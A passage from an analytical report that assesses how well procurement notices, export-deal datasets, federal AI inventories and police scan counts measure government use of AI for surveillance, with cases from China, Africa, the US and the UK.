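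The share of cameras intended for facial recognition can vary widely between places. Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in southern China, planned to buy at least 1,400 cameras from 2006 to 2019, about a fifth of them for facial recognition. Chongxin, a county in the north-west, sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019 and listed only five as compatible with facial recognition. But face-matching software can use images from any camera with a sharp enough picture, so officials could add AI to the others later.

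Spending figures also don't separate AI from other purchases. Notices that mention Sharp Eyes, a national programme to cover "key public spaces" with cameras, led to at least 14 billion renminbi ($2.1 billion) of spending between 2016 and 2020. That total excludes other surveillance programmes and includes a great deal that isn't AI. Xiqiao's order for 300 facial recognition cameras also covered poles, lights and the rental of fibre-optic cables. An analyst could count the whole order as surveillance AI or only the software, but many notices don't give separate prices.

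ChinaFile warns that what officials propose, or even buy, does not reliably predict what they install or how well they use it. Local governments run short of money and staff, and many were still trying to connect systems that didn't work together. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of China* page, police in Henan province later awarded Neusoft a contract, in September 2021, for a system that would have about 3,000 facial recognition cameras and create files on foreign journalists and international students. The documents describe the plan in detail, but nobody could confirm that the system ever ran.

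The notices are better evidence of what officials want. Two counties in Gansu province used identical wording to ask for software that would give each person on camera a daily risk score, based on behavior such as entering an area for the first time. A supplier or a higher office may have written the shared specification, so a notice may not reflect only the intentions of local officials.

### Predictive policing and DeepSeek

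Newer notices cover more than face matching. OODA Loop's *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* summarises a Financial Times analysis of more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people who knew about the contracts. Local governments were buying systems to track people, analyse their behaviour and predict unrest, as part of a national push towards predictive policing. The documents can show what police are buying, but there are too few to show how common such purchases are.

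The Chinese military has its own procurement website, so the Ministry of Finance database that Beraja and colleagues used probably contains few military purchases. Their figures are therefore hard to compare with the American ones, in which the Defense Department dominates. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, searched the military site for tools built on models from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. They found dozens of documents from the previous six months in which military buyers explicitly asked for such tools.

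The site publishes around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. Even 100 notices mentioning DeepSeek would be one in 45,000. This share doesn't show that AI is a negligible part of military buying, because a tender can specify a language model without naming DeepSeek, and the military also buys many other kinds of AI.

The military's uses of AI are also mixed. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a newspaper report that the army had begun to use DeepSeek's models outside combat and was exploring their use in combat. Some of the largest contracts Cheung and Lau described were for AI hardware, which can run almost anything. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* concludes that the Chinese military seems ready to use AI to expand its surveillance greatly, but a server purchase doesn't show whether the military will use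 it to analyse intercepted messages or to schedule repairs.

Cheung and Lau's evidence on police use comes mainly from journal articles and descriptions of pilot projects, not tenders. Some of these sources describe DeepSeek models that analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in video, but officers mostly used the models to draft documents and for other basic tasks. A count of tenders that name DeepSeek would be a poor measure of police use, because the company's main models are free to download and a police bureau can run one on its existing computers without buying anything.

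Civilian offices have adopted the same models. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* reports that governments in some of China's largest cities were using generative AI within two months of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025. If civilian offices adopt AI faster than the police do, surveillance's share of government AI will fall even if the police buy more AI.

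### How missing notices can create false trends

Both large studies of Chinese notices stop by mid-2020, and extending them has become harder. In 2023, news reports described new limits on overseas access to Chinese databases, including company registrations and procurement documents. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, found that the science ministry's website kept its work briefings only from late 2023 onwards, so they had to recover older ones from the Internet Archive. After they first collected one 2025 announcement, the ministry removed it and the documents it linked to. Those pages weren't tenders, and it is uncertain how many procurement notices have also been removed. Researchers can still reach some notices, as the work on DeepSeek and predictive policing shows.

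Missing notices can make surveillance purchases appear to rise or fall when they haven't changed. Suppose surveillance always accounts for 10% of all notices. If officials begin to withhold 40% of surveillance notices but only 10% of the others, surveillance's share of published notices drops to 6.9%. Now suppose officials publish every notice, but a tenth of those still online disappear each year. Someone collecting notices in 2026 will find about 48% of those from 2019 and 90% of those from 2025. If purchases stayed level, they would appear to have grown by nearly 90% between those two years.

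Analysts could measure part of this loss using the copies that researchers saved before 2020. They could draw a random sample of old notices, half from the police and half from other bodies, and look for each one on the official website from inside and outside China. Comparing the share missing from each half would show whether surveillance notices disappear faster than others, but not how many new ones officials never publish.

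ChinaFile's data end in May 2020, during the pandemic and a few months before the Sharp Eyes deadline, so the peak of 2018 and 2019 is a poor basis for claims about what has happened since. Local governments may have bought less once they had met their targets, or they may have moved from buying cameras to buying the software that analyses the footage. Either change would reduce the number of camera contracts.

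## What do export data on facial recognition show?

Chinese companies that supply facial recognition to police at home also sell it abroad, where they compete with firms from many other countries. Economists who searched company announcements found 1,636 international surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 15% of them and American companies 13%. These figures don't show surveillance's share of all AI exports, which is still unknown because official trade statistics don't count AI.

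### What customs officers record

Most countries classify traded goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of codes based on what an object is rather than its intended use. Heading 8525 includes television cameras, digital cameras and video camera recorders. Since 2022 it has had separate subheadings for high-speed, radiation-hardened and night-vision cameras, but most street cameras still share a code with webcams and consumer digital cameras.

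An analyst can use customs records to see how much one country spent each year on cameras from another. A sudden increase may indicate a large surveillance project. The records don't show who installed the cameras or whether any software identifies the people they film. Face-matching software usually crosses the border as a download, which leaves no customs record. The servers that run it have the same customs codes as servers for other uses, such as banking.

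Economists often use another list, the Standard International Trade Classification, but it is no better for this purpose. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues identified the 16 codes closest to ten "frontier technologies", such as robotics, drones and genomics. They found no code for AI, so they had to build their own list of deals.

### What export licences add

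Governments also require licences to export some goods, including "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives separate figures for cyber-surveillance items. In 2024, EU countries received 320 applications to export them, granted 293 licences and refused 13. In 2023, they granted 330 and refused 20.

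Few of these licences are likely to concern facial recognition. Of the 320 applications, 233 (73%) were for systems that intercept telecommunications. Ordinary face-matching software isn't on the EU's list of controlled items. An exporter may need a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if there is reason to think the buyer will use it for repression, but whether this rule is applied depends largely on what the exporter finds out and reports. A European company could therefore sell facial recognition to dozens of cities without adding to the 293.

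The licences also can't be converted into a share of trade. One licence may cover a single device or a national system, and a company with a licence may never ship anything. EU countries authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, but 47% of that was under "global" licences, which cover many shipments, and the Commission can't break these down precisely by item or destination. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced a review of the whole regulation. If the EU adds facial recognition to the list as a result, the number of surveillance licences will rise even if trade stays the same.

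Britain's system has the same limitation. According to the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025*, a product needs a licence if it appears on one of several control lists. The US Commerce Department proposed in July 2024 to require licences for facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance. Its best-known measure in this area, from 2019, restricts what American companies may sell to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance firms. Records of those restrictions cover the parts these firms buy, not the systems they export.

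### From 1,300 citations to 1,636 deals

Beraja and colleagues started with the sources behind the Carnegie Endowment's index of AI surveillance. A program downloaded the text of each source, and language software extracted the exporting country, the importing country, the company and the year. Research assistants then checked whether the source described a real deal. The team also searched the websites and news coverage of every company named in the Carnegie report, then repeated the process for surveillance AI companies listed in Capital IQ, a financial database.

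| Where they looked | Material searched | New deals | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's sources | 1,300 citations | 313 | 313 |
| Companies in the Carnegie report | 15,351 web pages and news items | 1,064 | 1,377 |
| Companies in Capital IQ | 2,878 companies | 259 | 1,636 |

The deals involve 36 exporting countries and 136 importing countries. China accounts for 250 deals (15.3%) and the United States for 215 (13.1%), while other countries account for more than 70%. China also leads in deals for "smart city" systems, which combine cameras with software for managing a city, with 158 to second-place Germany's 124.

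Carnegie's choice of companies strongly influences the result, since 84% of the deals come from the first two steps. The 2,878 companies in Capital IQ added only one deal for every eleven. This may be because Carnegie had already named most of the big exporters, or because smaller companies don't announce their foreign sales.

The label for the deals has also changed. Versions from 2023 call all 1,636 deals "facial recognition", while the April 2025 version calls the same number "surveillance AI". The newer label is safer because one of the team's own examples, an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets, need not involve facial recognition.

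### Why some reports give 201 and 128 deals

Other figures for the two leading exporters are also in circulation. The Brookings Institution published a version of the study in January 2023 in which Beraja and colleagues gave China 201 deals and the United States 128 in the introduction, but 250 and 215 in the data section, along with the full total of 1,636. By September 2023, they had changed the introduction to match the data section.

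The smaller figures are therefore probably left over from an earlier draft. The project goes back at least to March 2022, when the team circulated an outline titled *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2022). The mistake matters because the smaller figures put China 57% ahead of the United States (201 deals to 128), while the larger ones put it only 16% ahead (250 to 215). Not all press coverage repeated the mistake. Biometric Update's *How China outsells everyone on facial recognition surveillance* reported a lead of 10%, which comes from the 238 Chinese and 211 American deals among the world's 100 largest economies. It also gave the United States 48 partner countries to China's 83, but the 2025 version of the paper raises the American number to 57.

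### Does China specialise in surveillance AI?

A large country exports a lot of everything, so a high number of deals doesn't prove that it specialises in surveillance. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared AI with the 16 categories of other technology. For each pair of countries and each technology, they recorded whether the first had exported any to the second (1) or not (0). In simplified form, their model is

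trade = *a* + *b* × China + *c* × AI + *d* × (China × AI) + controls

where "China" is 1 if China is the exporter and "AI" is 1 if the technology is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The estimate of *b* is close to zero, so China is no more likely than others to export the comparison goods once the controls are included. The estimate of *c* is −0.36, because AI deals are rarer than trade in the other goods. The estimate of *d*, which measures China's special advantage in AI, is 0.47, with a standard error of 0.03.

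This means that the gap between AI and other technologies is 47 percentage points more favourable to AI when China is the exporter. Beraja and colleagues at one point describe this as China being 47 points more likely to export AI than other frontier goods. That can't be right, because they also find that among Chinese exports alone, AI deals are 60 points less common than trade in the other goods if the buyer is a mature democracy, and 38 points less common if it isn't, since China sells the other goods to almost every country.

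The comparison goods are an odd group that includes steam turbines, radioactive materials and ordinary passenger cars, because trade codes are too broad to isolate drones or driverless vehicles. Customs officers also record a shipment whether or not the seller wants publicity, while an AI deal enters the dataset only if somebody writes about it. If Chinese companies advertise their foreign projects more than their rivals do, part of the trading advantage estimated by the model will reflect that publicity.

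The small standard error is also weak evidence of precision, because it's hard to estimate uncertainty from a single country. As a better test, Beraja and colleagues ran the model again for each exporter in turn. China's advantage was the largest, and the American one was more than ten points smaller. China does seem to specialise in this trade, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

### Which governments buy it?

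The study classifies the 100 largest economies by their Polity scores, which rate political systems from −10 to 10. It counts those that score at least 7 as mature democracies and the rest as autocracies or weak democracies.

| | 48 mature democracies | 52 autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of deals | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Average number from China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Average number from the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
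| China's share of deals | 9% | 26% |
| US share of deals | 13% | 9% |

Mature democracies average more than twice as many facial recognition import deals per country as other countries, partly because they are richer. China's share of deals is nearly three times as high in the other countries as in mature democracies, but about three-quarters of the other countries' deals are still with suppliers outside China.

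One of the study's main findings, that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", holds only relative to their other imports. After controls for wealth and distance, these countries are 3.8 points less likely than mature democracies to import the comparison goods from a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap is 3.3 points smaller, so autocracies and weak democracies are about as likely to import it as mature democracies of similar size.

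The evidence about China's customers is stronger. Relative to its exports of other goods, China is 22 percentage points more likely to have an AI deal with an autocracy or weak democracy than with a mature democracy. The standard error is 10 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 42. The American estimate is −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Chinese aid doesn't appear to explain the pattern, since China's estimate hardly changes when the model controls for it.

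In the September 2023 version of their study, Beraja and colleagues state that 44% of Chinese deals and 24% of American deals are with autocracies and weak democracies. But the averages in the table imply about 60% for China and 27% for the United States. The study doesn't explain this discrepancy, though China's share is well above the American share either way.

### Imports in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues had found that Chinese police buy more AI after local unrest, and they looked for the same pattern abroad. They compared each country's imports of Chinese surveillance AI with its unrest in the same year, the two years before and the two years after. They used controls similar to those in their study of China, with countries in place of prefectures.

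Beraja and colleagues found that in autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest is associated with a rise of 7 percentage points in the chance of a Chinese facial recognition deal that year, or 9 to 10 points when more controls are added. The standard errors are 4 to 5 points, so the result is on the edge of statistical significance. For smart city deals alone, the rise is 4 to 6 points. Imports are not significantly higher before or after the unrest. They found no such pattern in mature democracies, in American AI exports or in China's exports of other technology.

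The researchers take the lack of an earlier rise as a sign that unrest causes the imports. But yearly data don't show whether a deal signed in a year of protests came before or after them, and a contract for a national camera network may take longer than a year to negotiate. The measure of unrest is also very broad. It is based on news reports and includes threats, demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. Heavy press coverage of a country could raise both its recorded unrest and the number of deals that researchers find. Press coverage would be a less convincing explanation if American deals were just as common and showed no pattern. But these countries average fewer than one American deal each over 14 years, so a pattern would be hard to detect.

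The study also links imports of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest to later declines in the fairness of elections. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. Groups this small would differ at least that much by chance nearly a fifth of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Imports of American surveillance AI are associated with a similar decline in election quality, although the estimate is less precise. Governments that are tightening control may buy the technology as one of several measures, so these associations aren't good evidence that the imports caused the declines.

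### How many deals are missing?

The dataset includes only deals that were announced. American companies may have good reason not to announce sales to unpopular governments, and three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have announced limits on such sales since 2018. Beraja and colleagues note that American firms publicise some of these deals, including one with Kuwait. They also compared China with the rest of the world excluding the United States, and the results hardly changed. China's apparent advantage therefore doesn't depend on American companies leaving deals unannounced, though the comparison doesn't show how many American deals are missing.

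Unreported deals could easily change the ranking of the two countries. If American companies had kept 35 more deals secret than Chinese companies, the true totals would be equal. Unreported deals are a less plausible explanation for the difference in customers. The dataset would have to be missing about 75 American deals with autocracies and weak democracies, on top of the roughly 50 it contains, to raise their share of American deals from 24% to China's 44%.

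The team also tested how often its procedure misses announced deals. Assistants read 206 sources about Google that the software had rejected and found two deals among them, an error rate of about 1%. Even this rate matters because the software rejected far more sources than it accepted. If each of the 1,064 deals from the second step came from one source, about 14,300 sources were left over. At the same error rate, these would contain about 139 more deals, and recall would be 1,064 / (1,064 + 139), or 88%.

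Two deals are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 3.5%, which implies a recall between 68% and 96%. Google is also an unusual test case because its announcements are mostly in English. The software had to translate many sources about other companies, and it may well miss more deals reported in Chinese or Arabic. A better test would use a random sample of rejected sources about many companies, with extra sources about Chinese firms.

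The dataset counts every deal equally, regardless of its value. Beraja and colleagues know the value of only about 5% of deals, or roughly 80. Among those, the median is $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for others, so they argue that the two groups' deals are similar in size. But companies may be more willing to publish some prices than others, and two groups with the same median can have very different totals if one includes a few huge contracts.

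Some of the buyers are businesses. The team included them because many are government subcontractors, but a company that buys face recognition for its office doors could count as much as a city police force. Private buyers don't account for the main results, which also appear in the smart city deals, where governments are the buyers. With only those deals, China's estimated advantage falls from 47 points to 38, and its tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies rises from 22 points to 24.

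Even if this dataset were complete and accurate, it couldn't show surveillance's share of AI exports, because the team searched only for surveillance deals. Another researcher could estimate that share, by number of deals, by using the same method on a random sample of all AI companies, recording every foreign sale and sorting the sales by purpose. The estimate could still be biased, because companies that sell medical software may publicise their sales more readily than companies that sell to the police.

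### What African governments paid

Studies of individual countries can provide prices, which the deal counts lack. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre, published a study of smart city surveillance in 11 African countries. Ozibo (2026), in *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment*, lists the costs and the number of smart cameras. The last column divides the costs by the number of cameras.

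| Country | Cost ($ million) | Smart cameras | Cost per camera ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | Unknown | – |
| Algeria | Unknown | 5,000 | – |
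| Rwanda | Unknown | 849 | – |

The listed costs add up to $1.93 billion, not the $2.1 billion in the headline. The study's average of $240 million per country implies a total of $2.16 billion for the nine countries with known costs, so at least one listed amount is probably too low. The true total must be higher still. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) explains that surveillance spending is often secret and that the public accounts were incomplete even for those nine countries.

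A count of deals can miss large differences in spending. Nigeria's spending equals about 21 Chinese deals of median size. Mauritius spent nearly as much as Nigeria but has far fewer people, so it spent roughly $360 per person, compared with $2 in Nigeria.

The cost per camera varies by a factor of more than 30, which is far too much to be explained by differences in the cameras alone. The packages also include items such as control rooms, data centres and networks. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a Chinese state bank might lend $250 million on condition that the government buys Hikvision cameras and a control centre from Huawei or ZTE. An analyst who records the loan as an AI export will therefore count a lot of construction and cabling as AI.

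Surveillance spending is even harder to separate from other spending in large development projects. According to *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, Kenya and China signed a $665.4 million agreement for a data centre in the planned city of Konza, which was also to have public safety and transport systems. That is three times the IDS figure for all of Kenya's smart city surveillance, so Kenya's place in the table could depend on how much of the agreement an analyst counts.

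The African figures support the finding that China is a major supplier, but they can't show its share of the world market. The South China Morning Post reports that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries. South Korea and Russia each supplied three. But the institute chose to study Chinese smart city technology, so Chinese companies were likely to be prominent in its figures.

Other researchers' lists of African buyers are quite different from the IDS study's. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries that use Chinese-backed smart city surveillance. It leaves out Nigeria, the biggest spender in the IDS study, but includes Ghana, Morocco and South Africa, which the IDS study doesn't cover. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* counts 16 governments that use surveillance technology from Huawei alone.

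The amounts depend even more on how surveillance is defined. *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts et al., 2023), an earlier study from the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), covered phone and internet interception, social media monitoring and biometric identity systems as well as cameras in public places. IDS's *African nations spending 1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* put Nigeria's spending on all of these at $12 per citizen, or about $2.7 billion. The $470 million for smart city systems is about a sixth of that, though the comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods and Roberts et al. did not try to list every contract. Much of the rest paid for technology that may contain no AI, such as equipment that intercepts phone calls.

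## What do counts of systems in use show?

Purchases and export deals are only indirect evidence of use, because an agency can buy a system and never switch it on, or build one itself without signing a contract. Lists of AI systems are more direct evidence. The US government's inventory of its own AI had 3,611 entries for 2025, about 8% of them concerning law enforcement. But defence and intelligence agencies don't report to it, and each entry counts once whether the system affects a few people or millions.

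### What American agencies have to list

Federal law requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI "use cases" every year, under rules set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to further an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Agencies are therefore counting purposes, so a single entry can cover a thousand cameras that serve the same purpose, while a chatbot used for two different purposes can appear twice.

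Many entries describe systems that are not in use. Agencies have to list AI systems they are developing, buying, piloting or using, as well as those they have retired since the previous inventory. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 1,040 of the 3,611 entries (29%) as deployed. Another 1,479 were in development or acquisition, 440 were pilots and 314 were retired. The other 338 have no clear status.

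The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, along with most basic and applied research. They can also report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents, on a separate list instead of as individual entries. One of the 20 is protecting an agency's computers, so the main inventory undercounts cybersecurity. Agencies may keep an entry off the public list if freedom of information law would let them withhold it, but OMB forbids withholding one just to avoid embarrassment.

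The defence exemption matters most for security AI in the broad sense, because the Defense Department accounts for about three-quarters of the money in federal AI contracts. The inventory has 285 entries for law enforcement and 53 for cybersecurity, together 9.4% of the total. If the Defense Department had listed 1,000 uses and all of them counted as security, the share would have been 29%.

### Law enforcement in the 2025 inventory

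Most of the law enforcement entries come from two departments. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 170 at the Justice Department and 86 at Homeland Security. Together these 256 entries make up 7.1% of the whole inventory. AI Analytics' total of 285 implies that all the other agencies had about 29:

| | All entries | Law enforcement | Share |
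|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 315 | 170 | 54% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 86 | 36% |
| All other agencies | 3,058 | 29 | 1% |
| Whole inventory | 3,611 | 285 | 7.9% |

(Justice's own list has 315 entries, one more than OMB's combined file.)

The 7.9% is a minimum for the law enforcement uses that agencies report, because they left the topic blank for many entries. The 12 topics that AI Analytics shows cover 2,865 entries, and the other 746 have either no topic or one outside those 12. If law enforcement is as common among the 746 as among the 2,865, its share of the inventory is 9.9%. If all 746 concern law enforcement, which is very unlikely, its share is 28.6%.

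The share also depends on whether the count includes planned systems. Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, found that law enforcement made up about 62% of Justice's deployed uses, while most of its pilots and planned systems were for administration and IT. Justice describes 188 of its entries as active. If those are its deployed systems, Justice alone has about 117 deployed law enforcement systems, or 11% of all deployed systems in the inventory.

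None of these percentages measures surveillance. Homeland Security's 86 entries include facial recognition, social media analysis and sorting smartphone data, but also an autonomous underwater vehicle, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Many of the FBI's entries are for translation, transcription and summaries, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. Some surveillance could also be listed under other topics. For example, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a program that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, which an official could reasonably file under IT.

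Anyone who wants the surveillance share would have to read the descriptions and apply a definition of surveillance. At two minutes per entry, that would take one person about 120 hours.

The inventory's "high-impact" label is a rough measure of a use's importance. Agencies must apply it if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Law enforcement accounts for 29% of high-impact entries (130 of 445), compared with 8% of all entries.

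Even the 29% could well be too low, because officials apply the high-impact label inconsistently. Brookings found that ICE marked tools as not high-impact if their output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked similar tools as high-impact. ICE excluded Palantir's ELITE, for example, on the grounds that it only produces addresses in a standard format. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains that ELITE helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants.

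### Why the growth rates mislead

The number of entries in the US federal AI inventory more than doubled in a year, from 1,757 to 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). But the 1,757 appears to come from an early version of the 2024 list. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) describes that version as current as of 16 December 2024, the day submissions were due. More entries arrived later, and OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had 2,133 by 23 January 2025. The rise from that total to 3,611 was 69%.

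Much of the remaining growth comes from NASA, which went from 18 entries to 425. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA had started to include research and development projects that it previously left out. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI hadn't changed much. Without NASA, the inventory grew from 2,115 entries to 3,186, or by 51%. NASA's new entries also reduce law enforcement's share of the inventory, which is 7.9% with them and 8.9% without them.

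Earlier jumps were even larger. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page lists 241 entries for 2024, 1,507% more than the year before, so the 2023 list had only 15. The department, which includes the FBI, surely used AI in more than 15 ways in 2023. The reporting rules have also changed from year to year. Agencies had to list every regression model, a basic statistical tool, in 2023 but not in 2024.

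Brookings concludes that some of the growth is probably real, which seems right given how many agencies have recently adopted chatbots. But that kind of growth can reduce the law enforcement share even as police use of AI expands. The FBI's law enforcement entries rose from 15 to 27 between 2024 and 2025, while its other entries rose from four to 23, so the law enforcement share of its list fell from 79% to 54%. The same comparison isn't reliable for the whole government, because OMB changed the topic categories between the two years.

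### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly found errors in the inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined about 1,200 entries from 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 agencies' inventories. Two agencies had listed things they later decided weren't AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the two cybersecurity entries in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, and officials told the auditors that one wasn't AI. The department hadn't been checking whether entries were AI, but it adopted a fuller review process later that year.

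GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS, is more useful for estimating what the public can't see, because the auditors had access to the agency's internal list of AI uses. In December 2024 that list had 107 uses, while the public list had 49. By June 2025 the internal list had grown to 126, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The auditors found problems in 62 entries, such as no stated benefit.

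Even the internal list left out several tools that the IRS's criminal investigators use to gather information online and build cases. Officials in that unit said that the earlier rules on commercial tools had been unclear, and that they might have left the tools out to keep information from people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven entries. That is few next to 126, but tools like these are especially relevant to a count of surveillance systems.

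Nextgov reports that Homeland Security's inspector general also found 66 uses initially missing from the department's mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition. For comparison, the department's 2024 list had 183 entries. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* (2026), but that gap matters much less because the agency's first inventory had only seven entries.

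The inventory's record of withheld entries is little help in estimating what is missing. AI Analytics finds 24 entries for which agencies declined to give details. Of these, 15 are from NASA and none are from Justice or Homeland Security, although Justice acknowledges that it withheld some information.

Entries can also be out of date. Homeland Security revised its list in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, but the January version still listed it as not yet deployed. ICE also changed the listed status of its licence-plate tool from deployed to pilot without explanation.

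Officials disagree about what counts as one entry. The IRS listed a model for selecting tax returns to audit as a single use, although it had begun as a research tool and two other units now used it to look for tax evasion. GAO thought these uses should be separate entries, but the IRS disagreed. Homeland Security lists Mobile Fortify, an app that checks people's faces and fingerprints against government records, twice because both ICE and the border agency use it. Justice merges entries when several of its offices use the same commercial tool for the same purpose. According to Brookings, some agencies list statistical programming languages as AI, which raises the total used to calculate surveillance's share.

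The counts probably understate law enforcement's share, because the entries that auditors describe as missing are often for police tools, although false entries have also turned up in several places.

### Counting countries

No worldwide inventory of this kind exists. The best-known substitute is the Carnegie Endowment's index of AI surveillance, which records whether each country's government has such technology. The index's author describes the latest edition in Feldstein (2022), *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*. It identifies 97 countries out of 179, or 54%, in which the state uses AI for public surveillance:

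| Type of system | Countries |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition in public places | 78 |
| Smart policing, such as crime prediction | 69 |
| Smart city or safe city platforms | 64 |
| Social media monitoring | 38 |

The average country among the 97 has between two and three of the four types. The index leaves out private uses, such as cameras in shopping centres. It also leaves out automated passport gates at airports, a large omission because they may be the only police or border system that matches many travellers' faces.

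Feldstein relied on public sources, so a "no" means only that he found no evidence. The true number of countries is probably higher than 97. The export deals that Beraja and colleagues collected, starting from Carnegie's sources, went to 136 countries by 2021, though some buyers were private companies. He may also have found more in open societies, where journalists and opposition politicians can ask what the police have bought. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reports that 52 of the 97 countries are democracies, but that doesn't show that democracies use the technology more intensively.

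The index records whether a country uses AI surveillance but not how much, so it becomes less informative as countries already marked "yes" install more cameras. It also doesn't record which governments use AI for other purposes, such as health or transport, so it can show how widespread AI surveillance is but not what share of AI use it represents.

It is also out of date. Feldstein last updated it in March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and most of the evidence dates from 2017 onwards. The Carnegie Endowment's web page, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, still describes an older edition with 176 countries. The 97 is best treated as a minimum for early 2022.

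### Counting faces instead of systems

Some British police forces publish figures on how much they use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare every passing face with a watchlist of wanted people. The table combines their figures with others from news reports and campaign groups:

| Place and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 3,100 |
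| Westminster, 2025 | Over 1 million | 147 | 6,800 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |
| London rail trial, reported September 2026 | Over 500,000 | 0 | – |

The number of arrests in London comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), and the number of faces comes from BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Westminster and Croydon figures come from Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) gives the Essex figures, and Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, describes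 the rail trial. Westminster and Croydon are both in London. The Westminster row partly overlaps with the London row, but the Croydon pilot began after the period covered by the London row.

These figures can reveal growth that a list of systems would miss. Statewatch reports 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026. At that rate the police would scan about 5.1 million faces in a year, roughly 70% more than in the year to September 2025. An inventory with one entry for the London police's live facial recognition would have the same entry in both years. (Statewatch also gives only 44 arrests for those four months. That is hard to reconcile with the 173 in Croydon, half of whose six-month pilot fell in the same period, so its London figures need some caution.)

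How activity is measured also matters. The rail trial led directly to no arrests, but it scanned half a million faces at a cost of £320,000, or about 64p each. Essex scanned more than four times as many faces as Croydon and made fewer arrests. Arrests are a reasonable measure of what the police gain, but the number of faces scanned is more relevant to people worried about surveillance, since nearly everyone scanned is not wanted for anything.

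London's three million face scans involve fewer than three million people, since a commuter who passes the same camera twice a day could account for hundreds of scans a year. Nobody has published how many different people were scanned.

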